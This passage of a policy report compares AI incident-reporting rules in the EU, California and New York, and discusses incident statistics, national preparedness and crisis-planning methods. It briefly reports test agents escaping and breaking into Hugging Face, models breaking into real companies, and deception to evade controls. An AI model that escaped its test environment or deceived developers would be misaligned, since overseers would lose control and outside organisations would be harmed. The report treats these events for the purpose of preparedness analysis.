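The robotaxis fall outside Article 73 because the amended Act doesn't apply that article to products covered by certain other safety laws, including those for road vehicles. California's frontier-model law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The harm from an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late would be far below that threshold, and driving software probably isn't a frontier model anyway. The California vehicle regulator's reporting rule works better here because it specifically covers immobilised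 cars.

Voice cloning is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the $25 million that Arup lost is a fortieth of California's threshold. Even the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 would count under California's law only if a frontier model had carried it out without meaningful human oversight. The maker of a voice-cloning tool may never learn that a fraudster used it. According to Orrick, EU transparency rules require a machine-readable mark on the output of tools that generate audio or video, and companies with older tools had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark might help a bank's software detect a fake, but it doesn't alert any authority to the fraud.

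The escaped agents are the hardest case. A research model under test is not a high-risk system on the EU market, so Article 73 doesn't apply. Another article of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. But nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the Act exempts research and testing on models before their release. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk is clearer, because it also asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches.

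California's law covers loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Otherwise, the clause on deception might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the clause could apply, but the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. A reluctant company could therefore find a reason not to report what a cautious one would. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, was broader and could have covered a model acting on its own in a way that revealed a greater danger, even if nobody had been hurt.

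Article 73 fits an accident like the chlorine example much better. If it happened in 2028 and people fell ill, the provider would have 15 days to report it, because AI that keeps a water supply safe is on the high-risk list and illness can be serious harm to health. But the provider only has to report if there is at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI contributed, so one that blamed the operator or the sensor might never file a report.

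### What incident counts can show

Mandatory reporting could eventually give a better count of AI incidents than the commonly used OECD monitor, which tracks media reports. The monitor's records rose by 70% between 2024 and 2025, from about 2,700 to 4,600. The World Internet Conference points out that these records include hazards (events that could have led to harm) as well as actual incidents.

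If the press had covered 10% of incidents in 2024 and 17% in 2025, the number of recorded incidents would have risen by 70% with no change in the actual number. Even a real 70% rise would not necessarily mean that AI had become more dangerous to use. If AI use had doubled over the same year, incidents per use would have fallen by 15%. Calculating a useful rate requires a count of how often people use AI in the relevant setting, and nobody publishes that count for, say, coding agents with access to live databases.

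Reports required by law will have a different weakness, which is that there will be few of them. Suppose California receives three reports in one year and six in the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, six or more of the nine reports would fall in the second year about a quarter of the time, so a headline about a doubling would be hard to justify.

Individual reports are often more useful than the total number of reports. One detailed account of the deletion at PocketOS was enough to show why a hosting company should delay every deletion, even if such cases are rare. Companies can learn the same lessons from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. None of the three laws has a general requirement to report them.

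### How prepared 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference also assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for AI risks, using information public by the end of August 2026. It graded each country on 22 indicators and counted the top two of five grades as "relatively stable arrangements":

| What the country can do | Share with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spot and monitor signs of risk | About two thirds |
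| Respond to incidents, recover and review what happened | Around 40% |
| Manage AI agents' permissions and trace responsibility | Around a third |
| Share warnings, cases and exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Collect incident reports and share near misses | Around a quarter |

About 16 of the 24 countries watch for AI risks in an organised way, but only about six have a reliable way to collect reports and share near misses. Outside monitoring can pick up new research or press stories, but it would not have revealed the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies, because only Anthropic had the logs.

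The grades measure published arrangements, which may differ from a country's real ability. A country could have a good emergency plan that it keeps secret, or could have published an impressive one that it has never tried. The comparison between income groups is particularly weak because only three of the countries were lower-middle or low income, so a change in one country's result would move that group's share by 33 percentage points. The World Internet Conference says the results should not be used to rank countries.

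### Planning for what a government must be able to do

Reporting laws depend on whoever receives a report being able to work out the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have hardly begun to check whether they can do this. Governments usually prepare for the risks that rank highest by likelihood and impact, which works badly for AI because estimates of likelihood differ widely.

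Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a varied set of crises and asking what a government would need to be able to do in each, as defence and disaster planners already do. The set covers four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks with AI, and cyberattacks with AI. Within each class, three questions, each with two possible answers, define the scenarios. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people have the technology, and whether the AI acts without human approval. This allows eight scenarios per class, or 32 in total, though the pilot has about 28.

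The questions are meant to stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US once used to plan for national emergencies concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The new method is also biased, because Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe scenario when more than one fitted the same combination.

Each of the 65 capabilities pairs an action with the thing it acts on. For example, "contain" plus "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that is in use. For each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and give two ratings from 1 to 3.

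### One capability scored

Mengesha and colleagues publish totals but no full set of scores for a single capability. The scores below are therefore only an illustration. They apply "contain plus deployment" to the Hugging Face break-in, taking it to mean a government's power to order a developer to stop running its agents:

| Criterion | What the rater asks | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the crisis create a need for this? | Yes |
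| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 2 out of 3 |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | No |
| Externalities | How much harm would the action itself do? | 1 out of 3 |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | No |

The effectiveness score depends on the earliest moment at which a government would know enough to act, which raters have to identify. Here that was between 19 and 21 July, when OpenAI traced the agents. An order to halt the test could have stopped them from moving further through OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had already shut them out. The order would not have been necessary, because OpenAI could stop the agents itself. Externalities are low because halting a test would cost the developer money and harm nobody else. A government without the legal power to halt a test could hardly have created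 that power in two days.

The scores then go through decision rules, each of which represents a strategy that a government might choose:

| Rule | What a capability needs to pass | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | Pass |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | Fail |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Pass |
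| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Fail |
| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence | Fail |

If OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to stop the agents, the capability would have counted as necessary and would also have passed the load-bearing rule. Planners repeat the exercise for every scenario and count how often the capability passes each rule. They do not need to estimate how likely any scenario is.

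### What the pilot found

The capabilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries rank near the top under most of the rules. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. At little cost, it could name a lead agency for each kind of crisis and check whether officials know whom to call at the AI companies.

The order was different under the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met it in one of 28 scenarios (4%), while containing a deployed AI system met it in nine (32%). Coordination seems to help in nearly every crisis but rarely ends one, so a government that only named a lead agency would still have the harder half of the work to do.

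The pilot also compared what each crisis would require with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Countries already have public health services and cybersecurity agencies that could do part of the work in a biological attack or cyberattack. Few officials have had to make a developer shut down a model, and the pilot suggests they could not learn how during the emergency.

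Some loss-of-control scenarios also needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each capability worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time, compared with 73% for a crisis that needed just three. Partial preparation may therefore achieve much less against loss of control than against a biological attack.

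Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are tentative. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did not use a panel of outside experts. Nobody has observed most of these crises, so a rater who already believes that loss of control would overwhelm a government will tend to rate governments as unready for it. The method also assumes a generally competent government and does not check what any particular country can do.

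The pilot's main limitation for accidents and crime is that none of its four threat classes covers fraud or ordinary accidents, such as a dosing error or a stalled fleet. Planners could add both fairly easily. They might classify accidents by whether one site or many are affected, whether people can run the service by hand, and whether the supplier can be reached. Until planners add these classes, a government cannot use the pilot to judge whether money for containing runaway models would do more good in hospitals' backup systems.

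### Putting probabilities back in

A finance ministry with a fixed budget will still want to know how much each risk might cost. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

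In the simplest version of their model, the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event, *X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, where both the number of events *n* and the size of each loss *Z* are uncertain. The average total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. For example, a $2 billion disaster that happens once in 20 years costs an average of $100 million a year. If analysts overlook a $10 billion disaster that happens once in 50 years, their estimate leaves out another $200 million a year, twice the amount they counted.

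Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones. Writing more scenarios reduces this problem but gives underwriters no data for pricing those scenarios, so their figures for AI could be as unreliable as the Delphi panel's. The exercise may be useful mostly because it makes underwriters work through the details. For example, to price the failure of an AI supplier shared by ten banks, an underwriter must ask how long the banks could operate without it.

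### Exercises

Agencies and companies also need to practice their plans. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held what it called the federal government's first exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated attack involving an AI system. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a playbook drawing on both in January 2025.

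The playbook mostly covers what a company should tell CISA and how CISA passes that information on. This suggests that the exercises exposed gaps in communication more than in technical skill. Companies share the information voluntarily. Because the playbook concerns cybersecurity, it would be little help with a stalled fleet or an operator's mistake.

Other fields have gone further with emergency planning. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization had several countries respond to an imaginary disease outbreak. It tested whether information reached the right people and whether countries could mobilise staff and coordinate with each other.

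An emergency exercise for AI could tell officials only what Hugging Face knew on 16 July, that an AI agent had broken in and nobody knew whose it was. The organisers could time how long officials took to identify the developer and find someone with the authority to stop the agent. In the real incident, this took three to five days, and the developer identified itself.

### Reporting burden

Companies object that they already report the same failure to several authorities, and the EU has tried to limit this duplication. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms covered by the EU's digital resilience rules must file a separate AI report only when an incident involves fundamental rights, such as discrimination in lending. Article 73 makes a similar exception for medical devices and lets any provider send an incomplete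 report first and finish it later.

These exceptions reduce paperwork, but they also spread the evidence across regulators. If an update to one AI model caused wrong doses in hospitals and wrong payments at banks, the health regulator and the financial regulator would each see only their own sector's incidents. They would recognise the common cause only if they compared reports or if the reports named the underlying model.

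If the threshold for reporting is too low, trivial reports could make serious ones harder to find. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* notes that the draft guidance counts downtime and sharp drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. Providers would have to report them only if they led to one of the harms listed in the Act. This keeps the number of reports manageable but excludes most near misses. A reasonable compromise would be a short, voluntary form for near misses that doesn't trigger an investigation.

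### Secrecy

Companies may fear that reporting an incident will help people sue them or show criminals how to repeat an attack. The EU's reporting form for general-purpose models addresses the first fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. California exempts reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027.

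Confidential reporting probably makes companies more candid, but it also limits what others can learn. Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed one. A confidential report to California's emergency office would not have prompted that search, and an anonymised summary the following year would have come too late. Regulators could avoid much of this delay by telling other developers the technical cause within days, while withholding the company's name and any details that would help an attacker.

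### Planning for the wrong crisis

Detailed plans can also prepare a country for an emergency that never happens. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues recount that the preparations did not anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. An official review later recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

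The UK's risk assessment still covers unfamiliar dangers poorly. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. The public register treats AI as a slow, chronic risk, not as a possible emergency. A separate national assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, could include AI emergencies, but Mengesha and colleagues found that no department is responsible for working out what such emergencies would require.

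The UK's failure over Covid-19 is a stronger argument against narrow plans than against planning. A stockpile of influenza drugs was of little use against a coronavirus, but laboratories that can quickly test for a new virus, and staff who can trace contacts, help against both. Likewise, a plan for the escape of one company's model may never be needed, but a phone number that reaches the duty engineer at any major AI supplier within minutes would help with a stalled fleet, a failure at several banks or a break-in by runaway agents. A government that copied only the pilot's four classes of threat could repeat the UK's mistake, because it would have no plan for a stalled fleet or a failure at several banks.
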